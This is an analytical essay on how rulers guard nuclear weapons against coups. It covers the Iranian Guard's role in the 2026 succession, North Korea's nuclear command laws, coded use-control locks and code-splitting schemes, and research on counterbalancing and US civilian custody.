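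Separate sets of interviews provide strong evidence that the Guard applied pressure. The evidence of threats is weaker. IranWire's *IRGC Threatened Some "Experts" to Secure Mojtaba Khamenei's Leadership* (2026) reports that Guard intelligence threatened members' families, and one of Hafezi and McDowall's sources, a former official from the reformist camp, also describes threats against critics. Fassihi describes appeals to duty and anger at America and Israel, which may have won many votes without threats.

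The Guard might have got its way without the missiles. It also had ground troops, an intelligence service and friends in the Assembly, and nobody describes a general threatening to fire at anyone in Tehran. The Guard already had its missiles during the 1989 succession, yet Hafezi and McDowall name a politician, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, as the kingmaker. He told the Assembly that the dying Khomeini had whispered Ali Khamenei's name to him. Holding the missiles was therefore not enough by itself. But in 2026 Iran was at war and depended on them, so the clerics had more reason to listen to the men firing them.

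By most definitions this was not a coup, since the Assembly voted and there was no ruler in office to overthrow. Measures against coups do little to stop a loyal force from waiting for a ruler to die and then picking the next one. One of Hafezi and McDowall's sources said the elder Khamenei had kept the Guard in check by balancing its views against those of politicians and clerics. That check depended on him and ended when he died.

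### Who depends on whom?

The Guard has gained influence since then, but analysts disagree about how much of it Mojtaba Khamenei controls. In June 2026 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel for the first time since April. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ahmad Vahidi, the Guard's commander, made the decision, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran's De Facto Leader Who Ordered The Recent Missile Attack on Israel* (2026). On 5 December John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that the Guard was "calling the shots" and could remove the leader if it disliked what he did. Rudaw's *CIA chief says IRGC calls the shots in Iran* (2026) notes that the constitution gives the Guard no such power. Ratcliffe was speaking in public about a wartime enemy, so he had a motive to make its leader look weak.

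Azizi (2026) argues in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new leader, is consolidating power. In August he filled six military posts in 48 hours (Sharifi, *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*). The same month he put Mohsen Rezaei in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei commanded the Guard in the 1980s, when it acquired its first missiles.

These appointments show that Mojtaba can choose among Guard men, but not that he controls the Guard. Sleiman (2026) notes in *The Militant Republic of Iran* that many of the newly powerful figures helped to engineer his selection. A better test would be whether he could dismiss a commander who refused to go, but no such case has become public.

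Mojtaba's isolation makes his position harder to judge. He was injured in the strike that killed his father, has not appeared in public since, and communicates in writing or through deputies. Whoever carries those messages can delay or perhaps alter them, and a missile commander who receives one may be unable to check it with him. In August 1991 the Soviet plotters had to cut Gorbachev's telephone lines to isolate him from his forces.

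Saddam dealt with the kingmaker problem by putting his son Qusay in charge of the loyal force. Qusay stayed loyal to the end, but the flight of Saddam's son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, showed that family ties did not guarantee loyalty. In Iran, the force instead chose the ruler's son as his successor.

If Iran ever built a nuclear weapon, the Guard would be the natural delivery force, because it has the long-range missiles. A leader who wanted separate custody would have to give the warheads to someone else, and for Mojtaba that would mean withholding them from the men who put him in office.

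## Reserving the order to one man in North Korea

A North Korean law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un, who has ruled the country since 2011, the sole right to order the use of nuclear weapons. It also provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The two provisions are hard to combine, because anyone able to launch after Kim's death must already have the means while he is alive.

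### The law of 2022 and what came before it

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted the law on 8 September 2022. Its 11 articles contain the country's most detailed official statements on nuclear command, according to NK News' *North Korea’s new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization*.

Article 3 puts the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of the president of State Affairs, who has "all decisive powers" over the weapons, as TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status* quotes it. The president is Kim, whose post is also translated as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body. The article also creates a nuclear command organisation to assist him. Under its last clause, if an attack puts the command system in danger, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately", according to an "operation plan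 decided in advance", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Since the system need only be in danger, Kim could still be alive when the condition is met, and the clause does not specify who judges whether it has been.

Article 4 requires the nuclear forces to carry out an order at once, and Article 7 requires them to be ready to do so at all times. Article 6 lists five conditions for use, which CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarises:

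- An enemy has used weapons of mass destruction or is about to.
- An enemy has attacked the leadership or the nuclear command body, or is about to, even with conventional weapons.
- An enemy has attacked important strategic targets, or is about to.
- North Korea needs nuclear weapons to stop a war from spreading or to seize the initiative in it.
- Some other catastrophe threatens the state's existence or the people's safety.

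The law of 1 April 2013, which this one replaced, was much narrower. It allowed nuclear weapons to be used to deter or answer an attack by a nuclear state, and ruled out using them against non-nuclear states that did not join in such an attack.

The 2013 law gave the final decision to the supreme commander of the army, who was also Kim. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, argues in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), that the change of title moved the decision from the military to the national level, where political considerations count for more. That may be true on paper, but Jun Bong-geun, a former South Korean presidential adviser, writes in APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that command still belongs to one man and that the assisting body will be "very nominal".

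The assembly wrote the nuclear policy into the constitution in September 2023, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). A March 2026 revision, which South Korea's government released in May, dealt with command more directly. Article 89 puts Kim in command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the power to use them to a national command organisation, according to the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*.

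| | 2013 law | 2022 law | Article 89 of the 2026 constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order use | Supreme commander (Kim) | President of State Affairs (Kim) | Chairman of the State Affairs Commission (Kim) |
| Role of a command body | None | Assists him | May receive use authority from him |
| If an attack endangers command | No provision | Automatic strike | No provision |

Some press reports in May 2026 said that the constitution now required an automatic strike, but they probably conflated an old clause in the nuclear law with the new power to delegate. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* made the claim about the constitution, and The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quoted a "revised" Article 3 of the nuclear law. The quoted wording is almost the same as in the 2022 law.

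That power may not be new in practice either. 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, argues in its *Quick Take* (2026) that plans for others to take over in wartime have most likely existed for years. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, points out in *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) that North Korea had never before mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command.

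### If Kim dies first

If only Kim can order a launch, an enemy can try to disarm North Korea by killing him. South Korea has plans for strikes on the North's missiles and leaders, and Kim named those plans in his speech on the 2022 law. The Trump administration privately updated its own plans for such a strike in 2017, according to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward cited in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*.

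The automatic clause is meant to make killing Kim pointless. Ankit Panda, an American specialist on North Korea's arsenal, explains in 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy* that enemies should not expect to escape retaliation by killing Kim or cutting him off from his forces. For the threat to be real, somebody or something else must be able to release the weapons, and a plotter could exploit any such arrangement.

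| How the strike might happen | What must exist while Kim is alive | What a plotter could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A machine sends the order | Sensors and a transmitter that can release the weapons | Control of the sensors |
| An official confirms Kim's death | An official whose order the crews will accept | The official gains the arsenal by declaring Kim dead |
| The command body takes over | Delegated authority and working communications | A small group to recruit or arrest |
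| Field commanders follow standing orders | Usable weapons in the field | Any one of those commanders |

Analysts disagree about which of these North Korea has in mind. Lee thinks the clause refers to something like the Soviet "dead hand", which would launch a special missile to broadcast firing orders to the missiles that survived an attack. He expects North Korea to build such a system only in the long term, and he thinks it is a mistake to read the clause as predelegation. Stratfor's *North Korea* (2022), by contrast, reported that the law decentralised most control over launches. Panda told Reuters, in an article carried by The Business Standard, that he expected North Korea to rely on people for now. For example, the ruling party's first secretary could release the weapons by confirming that Kim had died in a conflict.

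Panda's version, which relies on people, is more plausible than an automatic launcher, at least for the next few years. North Korea has weak early-warning systems, and an automatic launcher with poor sensors would endanger North Korea itself. The 2026 constitution also suggests that Kim would rely on people, since it lets him delegate only to an organisation.

Delegation is hard to time, though. If Kim delegates early in a crisis, other people can launch while he is still alive and worried about them. But he may die before he can delegate if he waits for the first bombs, since Ali Khamenei died on the first day of the 2026 attack on Iran. Kim could prepare an order that takes effect only on his death, but somebody would still have to determine that he was dead.

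That judgement could be difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that the command body loses contact with Kim once every five years because of a technical fault and once a century because of an attack. An attack would then be the cause of about 5% of the losses of contact (0.01 out of 0.21). Officers would need other evidence, such as explosions in Pyongyang, but a violent coup could produce some of the same evidence.

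### Who has the warheads?

Outsiders know very little about custody of the warheads. In the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System*, written before the 2022 law, the defence analyst Myeongguk Cheon describes the 2013 law's provisions on storage and management. Cheon found no official description of nuclear command and little civilian research on it. The 2022 law goes into more detail about safety and security, but neither law names the organisation that keeps the warheads.

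The missile units are easier to trace. In 2014 North Korea put them under a single command, usually called the Strategic Force. It is the main force for delivering nuclear weapons but probably not the only one, since rocket artillery units have also practised nuclear strikes.

In March 2023, North Korean state media reported a two-day exercise in which units practised switching to a nuclear counterattack and then fired a missile with a dummy warhead. Later that month they announced a computerised system for managing the country's nuclear weapons, called *Haekbangasoe*, or "nuclear trigger". In April 2024 they reported that rocket artillery units had taken part in an exercise under this system for the first time. The announcements suggest that Kim wants orders to pass through one national network. It is unclear whether the network can physically prevent an unauthorised launch or only carries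 messages. Lee expects staff of the command organisation to send release codes directly to launch units, but he infers this from how other countries work.

Photographs from March 2023 showed Kim inspecting small warheads with staff of the Nuclear Weapons Institute, which develops them. He visited the institute again in June 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *Kim Jong Un Orders Expanded Battlefield Nuclear Role After Touring Warhead Facilities*. Kim's visits are weak evidence that the institute also keeps the finished warheads, much as the Soviet atomic industry did until 1958.

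Arceneaux's view that North Korea holds its weapons centrally until early in a crisis is therefore also largely an inference. The 2022 law gives some reason to doubt it. Jun thinks the law's requirement to launch "in any conditions and circumstances" calls for a higher state of alert than most small and medium nuclear powers keep. If North Korea meets that requirement, at least some warheads must be on or near their missiles. In June 2026 Kim also ordered a wider range of battlefield missions for tactical weapons, which would be hard to carry out if the warheads were kept in a distant central store.

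Several bodies watch the North Korean armed forces. Political officers report to the party, military counterintelligence looks for disloyal soldiers, and a separate Guard Command protects Kim. They very likely also watch the missile crews and warhead handlers, but it is not publicly known which of them has men at the warhead storage sites or whether those men could stop a warhead from being removed.

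### Does it protect Kim from a coup?

Because only Kim has the right to order a launch, no general can pass off his own order as lawful. But this rule does not stop a general who has a complete weapon from using it. To prevent that, Kim has to rely on separate custody, codes or the loyalty of the crews, and there is little evidence for any of the three.

The automatic clause does not cover a coup, because it requires an attack by "hostile forces" and directs the strike at them. A strike on plotters in Pyongyang would also endanger the leadership the clause is supposed to protect. Jun reads the list of conditions for use in Article 6 as also allowing nuclear weapons to preserve Kim's rule in a crisis with internal causes. The article is vague enough to support that reading, but Kim would have to give the order himself, and competent plotters would cut his telephone lines first, as Gorbachev's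 opponents did at Foros.

The clause might still deter some plotters by accident. If they killed Kim during a confrontation with the United States, the command body could mistake the killing for an American strike and start a nuclear war. To prevent that, the plotters would have to convince it quickly that the killers were North Korean, which would mean confessing to people who might shoot them. Foreign governments considering helping a plot would also have to weigh the risk of nuclear war.

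Plotters could avoid much of this danger by capturing Kim alive when there is no crisis, or by recruiting the head of the command body beforehand. They would also know better than Washington whether the automatic system works. A threat that is partly bluff can frighten a foreign government but is less likely to deter the officers who run the system.

A successor could also be a danger, because an official who can release the weapons by confirming Kim's death has something to gain from that death. A committee would be safer, and under Article 89 Kim can delegate only to an organisation, which 38 North thinks answers to his own State Affairs Commission. The constitution's articles on his office do not name anyone to take over if he dies. The assembly, which has 687 seats by ISW's count, elects the chairman, so a lawful replacement might take some time. The lack of a named successor means no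 deputy has an automatic claim to the arsenal, but it could also leave several people claiming it at once.

### Would anyone obey?

An officer told to retaliate for a dead ruler would have to decide whether to obey. American policy is to end the Kim regime if North Korea uses nuclear weapons. That threat could not deter Kim once he was dead, but his officers and their families would still have a great deal to lose. Kim could no longer reward or punish them, and they might get better terms by holding their fire and using the weapons to bargain.

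Officers would also hesitate if they were unsure that Kim was dead. An officer who launched because he wrongly believed Kim was dead could expect to be executed if he survived the war. Waiting for confirmation would seem safer for him, even if the delay let the enemy destroy the missiles.

But crews might never learn that Kim was dead, and could carry out what looked like a normal order from the usual headquarters, as they had in exercises. Officers who expected the enemy to kill them anyway would also have less reason to hold back. If Kim had given launch authority to lower commanders, a few of them might be enough to carry out a launch. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that such delegation could increase the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation.

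Iran's forces kept fighting after Khamenei's death. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, notes that the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and, with Israel, had unprecedented intelligence on Iranian leaders' locations. Iran's governmental structure still survived. He thinks intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good. But Iran's missiles were conventional, so the commanders who fired them did not have to expect nuclear retaliation for each order.

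An American president could not safely assume that North Korean officers would refuse an order to launch, and that doubt may be enough to deter a foreign attack. It protects Kim less against his own officers, who might remove him without giving anyone a reason to launch.

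## Coded locks as a substitute for separate custodians

A use-control lock can physically stop an officer who has both the warhead and the missile from using them, because the officer also needs the code. Kim Jong Un's sole right to order a launch provides no such physical barrier. A lock could therefore replace a separate custodian, but someone has to keep the codes, and the ruler has to trust that person too.

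### What the lock does

American coded locks are called permissive action links. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines one as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. Broadly, the lock interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm, and the right code completes it. On later American models, too many wrong codes disable the weapon, so a thief cannot try every combination.

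Some American weapons have further protection. An active protection system senses tampering and automatically damages critical parts. A command disablement system lets the people guarding a weapon disable it.

Some missile crews are restrained by the launch system rather than by the lock on the warhead. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the warheads on American silo and submarine missiles are already unlocked when they go onto the missile, but the crew needs a code from outside before it can launch.

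### Locks for the weapons in Europe

By the early 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter in a textbook on security engineering, quotes an account of an inspection at a German airfield. A German pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

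President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit them with locks, according to the National Security Archive. On 6 June 1962 he ordered locks for all the weapons with NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*. (Anderson presents the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis came four months later.)

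Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had set out four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

- It could stop a single psychotic individual.
- It could satisfy the legal and political requirement that America control its weapons.
- It could stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle.
- It could make the weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized them.

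The last aim is the closest to stopping a coup. Wiesner thought the locks available in 1962 could not fully achieve it, and that engineers would first have to develop a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. But he expected the existing locks to deter unauthorised use by the troops who held the weapons.

Wiesner also pointed out that commanders at any level could hold the code numbers. Even the American officer guarding a weapon could hold its code, which would leave the weapon as ready and as loosely controlled as it was without a lock. A lock therefore centralises control only if the codes are kept centrally.

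He estimated that the whole programme would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964, but it took much longer. In 1974, when two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) fought each other, the American defence secretary learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no permissive action links. Anderson writes that about half the American warheads in Europe still used four-digit locks twenty years after development began. Newer models used six-digit codes, and later twelve-digit ones.

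### Eight zeros

An American argument about the Minuteman, a nuclear missile kept in underground silos, shows how little a coded lock does when the launch crews know the code. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he described asking Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, about the locks on these missiles. McNamara believed they had been working since the 1960s. Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros and that every crew knew the combination. McNamara angrily asked who had authorized that.

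In a response to Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It also described launch codes that the control centres did not store, according to Commonplace Facts (2020).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In a 1973 manual, the Air Force instructed crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. To unlock the missiles, a crew member only had to turn a switch. The March 1978 checklist was the first to include a step for inserting an unlock code.

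According to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command wanted to save money by having fewer crews serve more often, and it planned to let one of the two people on duty sleep. Because this weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, the command took the enabling code out of the launch centre, so that a crew could not unlock its missiles until it received the code with a valid launch order.

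The Air Force may be right in a narrow sense, because the 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that became available when the crew turned the switch. The zeros may have been the panel's resting position, and the real code may have been a different one inside the equipment. But everything a disloyal crew needed to unlock the missiles was still in the room. The official history supports Blair on this point, because it describes the change as ending the launch centre's "independent launch capability".

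In this rare case, a lock openly replaced a human check. The case also shows how hard it is for a leader to know whether a lock is protecting him. McNamara had run the Defense Department for seven years and was still mistaken about the locks decades later. An autocrat who ordered such locks would rely on the missile force to tell him that they worked, unless he sent inspectors from outside it.

### Who keeps the codes?

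Coded locks shift the custody problem from the warheads to the codes. Whoever holds the codes can release the weapons without controlling their transport or storage, so the ruler has to guard against him in much the same way as against a custodian of the warheads.

The United States guards missile codes as well as missiles. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that the Minuteman codes come from both the National Security Agency, which is an intelligence service, and the military's Strategic Command. A U.S. Air Force safety rule requires two people to guard a launch site continuously in certain circumstances, such as when nobody can monitor it remotely. The rule applies whether the site contains an armed missile or only codes or parts of codes.

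The Soviet Union adopted coded locks later. American officials had offered it the technology by 1971, but it was not interested. Podvig writes that early Soviet weapons had no blocking devices, the Soviet equivalent of permissive action links. Orders carried an authorisation code, which units compared with one that the General Staff had sent them in advance. Loyal crews could use the codes to check whether an order was genuine, but the codes could not stop a disloyal crew from using its weapons.

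From the late 1960s Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. By September 1991 all Soviet long-range weapons, including those on submarines, had electronic locks, according to testimony in the Los Angeles Times.

These locks restrained the missile crews but not the General Staff, which held the codes throughout the coup of August 1991. The locks did not create a second institution that could refuse the generals.

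A government also wants spare copies of the codes in case an enemy destroys its headquarters, so the codes end up in more places. In the late 1990s, Blair reported a CIA warning that the Russian codes might be held fairly widely at alternative command centres. The CIA also thought some submarine crews might be able to fire on their own. If so, the locks described in 1991 gave Moscow less protection than they seemed to.

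Schneier (2012), in *Russian Nuclear Launch Code Backup Procedure*, repeats a Russian spokesman's story about the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces. In 1980 inspectors asked General Georgy Novikov what he would do if a launch order came and the safe containing the codes would not open. He said he would knock the lock off with a sledgehammer he kept nearby. The inspectors criticised him severely, but the head of the General Staff said he was right. Because Novikov kept the sledgehammer near the safe, the real safeguard was his loyalty rather than the lock.

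The theft of a code is also harder to notice than the theft of a warhead, because someone can copy a code and leave the original where it was. Even an outright loss can go unnoticed. Arms Control Wonk (2010) recounts General Hugh Shelton's claim that President Clinton's card of nuclear strike authorisation codes was missing for months, though those codes prove the president's identity and do not unlock the weapons. On the other hand, a ruler who suspects a code's keeper can change the code much faster than he can move his warheads to another depot.

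Very little is known about coded locks in China and Pakistan. Both countries probably have them, but neither Cunningham nor Khan establishes who keeps the codes. If Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division holds both the codes and the warheads, the locks restrain missile crews and thieves but not the Division.

### Splitting a code

A ruler can avoid trusting one keeper by dividing the code. In 1979, George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a way to divide a code among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it and fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. This is better than giving half the digits to each of two people, because each would then have only the other half to guess, and losing either person would make the weapons unusable.

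The simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the code is 7. The ruler picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. He gives three holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. If the first and third meet, they see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. They subtract 3 from 10 to get the line's height at *x* = 0, which is the code, 7.

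The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 10), and a line through that point could start from any code. Practical systems use arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, which keeps every possible code equally likely. To require three holders, the ruler uses a curve that takes three points to determine. The method works for any secret number, including the key to an encrypted file of AI model weights.

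A higher *k* lowers the ruler's risk of seizure but raises the risk of paralysis. Suppose each of three holders has a 10% chance of being disloyal and a 10% chance of being unavailable when the government needs him, and that all these chances are independent. Plotters can rebuild the code if at least *k* holders are disloyal, and the government is paralysed if fewer than *k* are available.

| Holders needed | Chance of seizure | Chance of paralysis |
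|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |

If there are three code holders, each with an independent 10% chance of being disloyal and 10% chance of being missing, the risks depend on how many holders are required. If all three are required, plotters have a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of getting the code, but the government has a 27.1% chance (1 − 0.9³) of being unable to use it. If any one is enough, the two probabilities are reversed. If any two are enough, both probabilities are 2.8%, which is the 2.7% chance that exactly two holders are disloyal or missing plus the 0.1% chance that all three are.

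Requiring two of three holders to rebuild the code is a good compromise, and adding holders can reduce both risks further. If any three of five can rebuild it, each risk falls to about 0.9%. Adding separate warhead custodians cannot reduce both risks, because each extra body that must consent makes a valid order more likely to fail.

Independence matters as much for code holders as it did for custodians. If the holders all make the same choice half the time, as in the earlier example, the chance of seizure is 6.4% when two of three holders are needed to unlock the weapon, and still 5.4% when three of five are needed. The risk of paralysis also depends on independence, because one missile could kill several holders in the same building.

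People who share a duty may also do it less carefully. Anderson gives the example of an aircraft that mistakenly carried six American cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. Five separate checks should have caught the error. If each check had independently had a one in ten chance of missing it, the chance of all five missing it would have been one in 100,000. But ground crews skipped inspections, a control centre did not check the identification numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing with the live missiles. The warheads were missing for 36 hours.

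A ruler can also give some holders more weight than others. Anderson imagines a British rule that would let two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals rebuild the code if the prime minister were assassinated. A ruler who feared his army could require more generals, or make a civilian's share essential.

A split code would also make it harder for a North Korean official to gain control of the arsenal by declaring Kim dead, because he would need several colleagues to contribute their shares. Kim could keep the whole code himself and use the shares only as a backup. But, as with any delegation, the holders would have to receive their shares while he was still alive, and enough of them could then act together against him.

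### Locks compared with guards

Locks are cheap, at roughly $3,300 per weapon in 1962 dollars if Wiesner's $23 million is spread over Anderson's figure of 7,000 weapons. A separate warhead service needs depots, trucks, guards and housing, which at Makarov-1 in Ukraine meant a closed town. Locks save less than this suggests, because a government still has to guard locked weapons. Otherwise someone could steal a warhead for its material, or use it to threaten people who do not know whether it works.

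More importantly, locks let a government keep its warheads on its missiles. The American military came to accept permissive action links partly because they let it disperse weapons in a crisis without giving up control of them. For a ruler who fears both a surprise attack and his own officers, a lock eases the always-never dilemma in a way that a distant depot cannot. The dilemma remains, however, because the code still has to reach the crew. Blair thinks the Strategic Air Command chose all-zero codes because it worried more about a code delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised launch.

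A lock also makes the ruler dependent on whoever built it. He probably cannot judge the design himself, and the engineers who can may know of weaknesses that he does not. Technicians must be able to open a weapon for repairs without learning the code that would unlock the rest. If the lock is foreign, the ruler may also suspect that the supplier has kept a way to disable the weapons. China asked the United States for help with locks in the 1990s, and would have had to consider this risk if the United States had agreed.

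Anderson describes how arms-control engineers dealt with a similar suspicion about monitoring equipment. They proposed that one side build several devices and the other choose some to take apart. An autocrat could have a rival laboratory inspect his locks in this way, but this would teach more people how they work.

Guards can recognise a plot, call for help or refuse an order that looks wrong, as the Soviet base head did when General Kulikov asked for warheads without a written order. A lock opens for anyone who has the right code. Unlike a lock, though, guards can be persuaded to help plotters, and they may change sides if the coup seems to be winning.

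It is uncertain how long a lock would hold against someone who has the weapon. Anderson quotes the American belief that even a thief with drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not detonate a modern weapon without the code. That belief applies to the best American designs, and there is no comparable evidence for other countries' locks. Designers also have to assume that a hostile government with several stolen weapons would sacrifice some to get one that worked.

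Coup plotters usually have neither the time nor the specialists to defeat a coded lock. The Soviet plotters of 1991 held power for three days, so a lock that held for a month would have been enough against them. Blair also mentions Ukraine, which was tempted to take control of the Soviet weapons on its territory when it became independent. But a breakaway government can keep the weapons for years and have its own engineers work on the locks.

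## Does separate custody prevent coups?

Locks, distant depots and rival custodians can keep a usable nuclear weapon out of a coup plotter's hands, but he may not need one to take power. Nobody has measured whether separate custody makes coups rarer or less successful. Political scientists have measured the effects of counterbalancing the army with other armed bodies, and their results suggest the possible benefits and limits of separate custody.

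### What counterbalancing does

The Middle Eastern cases look encouraging for rulers. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in the last of them, was still president when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. So was Saddam Hussein, who had become Iraq's president in 1979. Both men relied on parallel forces and several competing security agencies. The danger of having only one agency had become clear in Iraq in June 1973, when its sole security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly carried out a coup.

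Quinlivan also argues that training officers well can make their coup plots easier to discover. Skilled officers can estimate how much force they would need to beat the ruler's guard, so they try to recruit more units before they move. Each extra recruiting conversation makes discovery more likely.

These cases cannot show how much the parallel forces contributed, because Quinlivan picked regimes that had survived. De Bruin (2021) makes the same criticism of many earlier studies in *6+1 Questions*. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, and included rulers who fell.

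De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces, but that these rulers do not face fewer attempts. Creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year, probably because officers resent the rival. A rival armed force also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

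The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the kind of force a ruler creates. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin found that new militias and intelligence services raise the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. She concedes that she cannot rule out the reverse, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

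Other researchers disagree about how well counterbalancing works. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, used a global sample from 1961 to 2000 and found that it deters coup activity. The answer depends partly on what is measured. Sudduth reports that Powell found fewer coup attempts and successes where paramilitary forces were large relative to the army, but no effect from the number of separate military organisations. She also describes a 2015 study by Böhmelt and Pilster, which found that counterbalancing had no effect on whether coups succeeded and that attempts were least common at moderate levels of counterbalancing.

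More recent work concentrates on timing. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats military retaliation as a serious risk for a dictator who divides his forces, and examines how a failed coup affects his ability to divide them. That risk fits De Bruin's finding that the period just after a ruler creates a new force is dangerous.

There is better evidence that coup-proofing makes armies fight less effectively. Sudduth describes a study by Pilster and Böhmelt of military engagements between 1965 and 1999, which found that attackers lost more men for each defender they killed if they had coup-proofed more heavily than the defender. Quinlivan gives examples that may explain why. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria gave its new T-62 tanks to Asad's guard and two other divisions instead of the divisions that made the first assault, while Egypt put its T-62s in the brigades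 that led its attack. In 1990, according to Iraq's chief of staff at the time, the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

### Why the results may not apply to warheads

De Bruin also examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that counterbalancing worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard can expect a new regime to demote them or disband their unit, so they fight for the old one. The difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces mattered much less.

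This weakens the argument that separate custody prevents coups, which is mostly about coordination. Custodians also have less reason than a palace guard to fight for the ruler, since any new government will need people to look after its warheads.

The comparison is not exact, because a custodian can help by refusing to release the warheads. He does not have to defeat anyone, at least until the plotters send troops. His refusal can keep them from threatening to use the warheads, but it will not stop them from arresting the president.

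### American civilians with custody

Separate custody is not a reliable sign that a ruler fears a coup, because the United States used it despite having a loyal army. From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had custody of every American nuclear weapon. The main source for what follows is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret Pentagon study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

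Congress created the Commission in 1946, and the army handed over its bombs at the end of that year. Supporters of the law believed that scientists would cooperate more readily with civilians, and that civilians answerable to the president should control such a powerful weapon. A few also worried that officers, because of their authoritarian training, would not respond enough to the public will. That worry is more about democracy than coups, though the two concerns overlap.

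The military kept asking for custody of the weapons. General Kenneth Nichols argued in 1948 that men who would use a bomb in battle had to have handled, assembled and repaired it. The services also argued that divided control might fail in an emergency. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the military could not become expert enough to spot the improvements the bombs needed. President Truman sided with the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1948, a month after the Soviet blockade of Berlin began. He called custody a proper function of civil authorities and cited its close connection with weapons research.

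Civilian custody was never much of a physical barrier. By 1950 a storage site called Baker had eleven Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, including roughly 200 guards. The civilians could insist on a proper presidential order, but they could hardly have resisted a general whose men guarded the bunkers.

The Commission then lost custody in stages:

| Year | What the military received |
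|---|---|
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts of bombs, for storage in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers |
| 1951 | A small number of nuclear components, which it moved to Guam |
| 1953 | Nuclear components to match the other parts on ships and at some overseas bases |
| 1955 | More weapons, but only those with yields of up to 600 kilotons |
| 1959 | All weapons at or assigned to military units, about 82% of the stockpile |
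| 1967 | The remaining finished weapons |

Between 1955 and 1959 the Commission officially kept custody of the biggest bombs, even at bomber bases and on ships. At first it sent civilian custodians to live alongside the bombs. This proved awkward at sea, and in 1956 the Commission began appointing the commanding officers of the ships and bases as its custodians. The officer who commanded the bombers then also held their warheads, so custody was no longer separate in practice.

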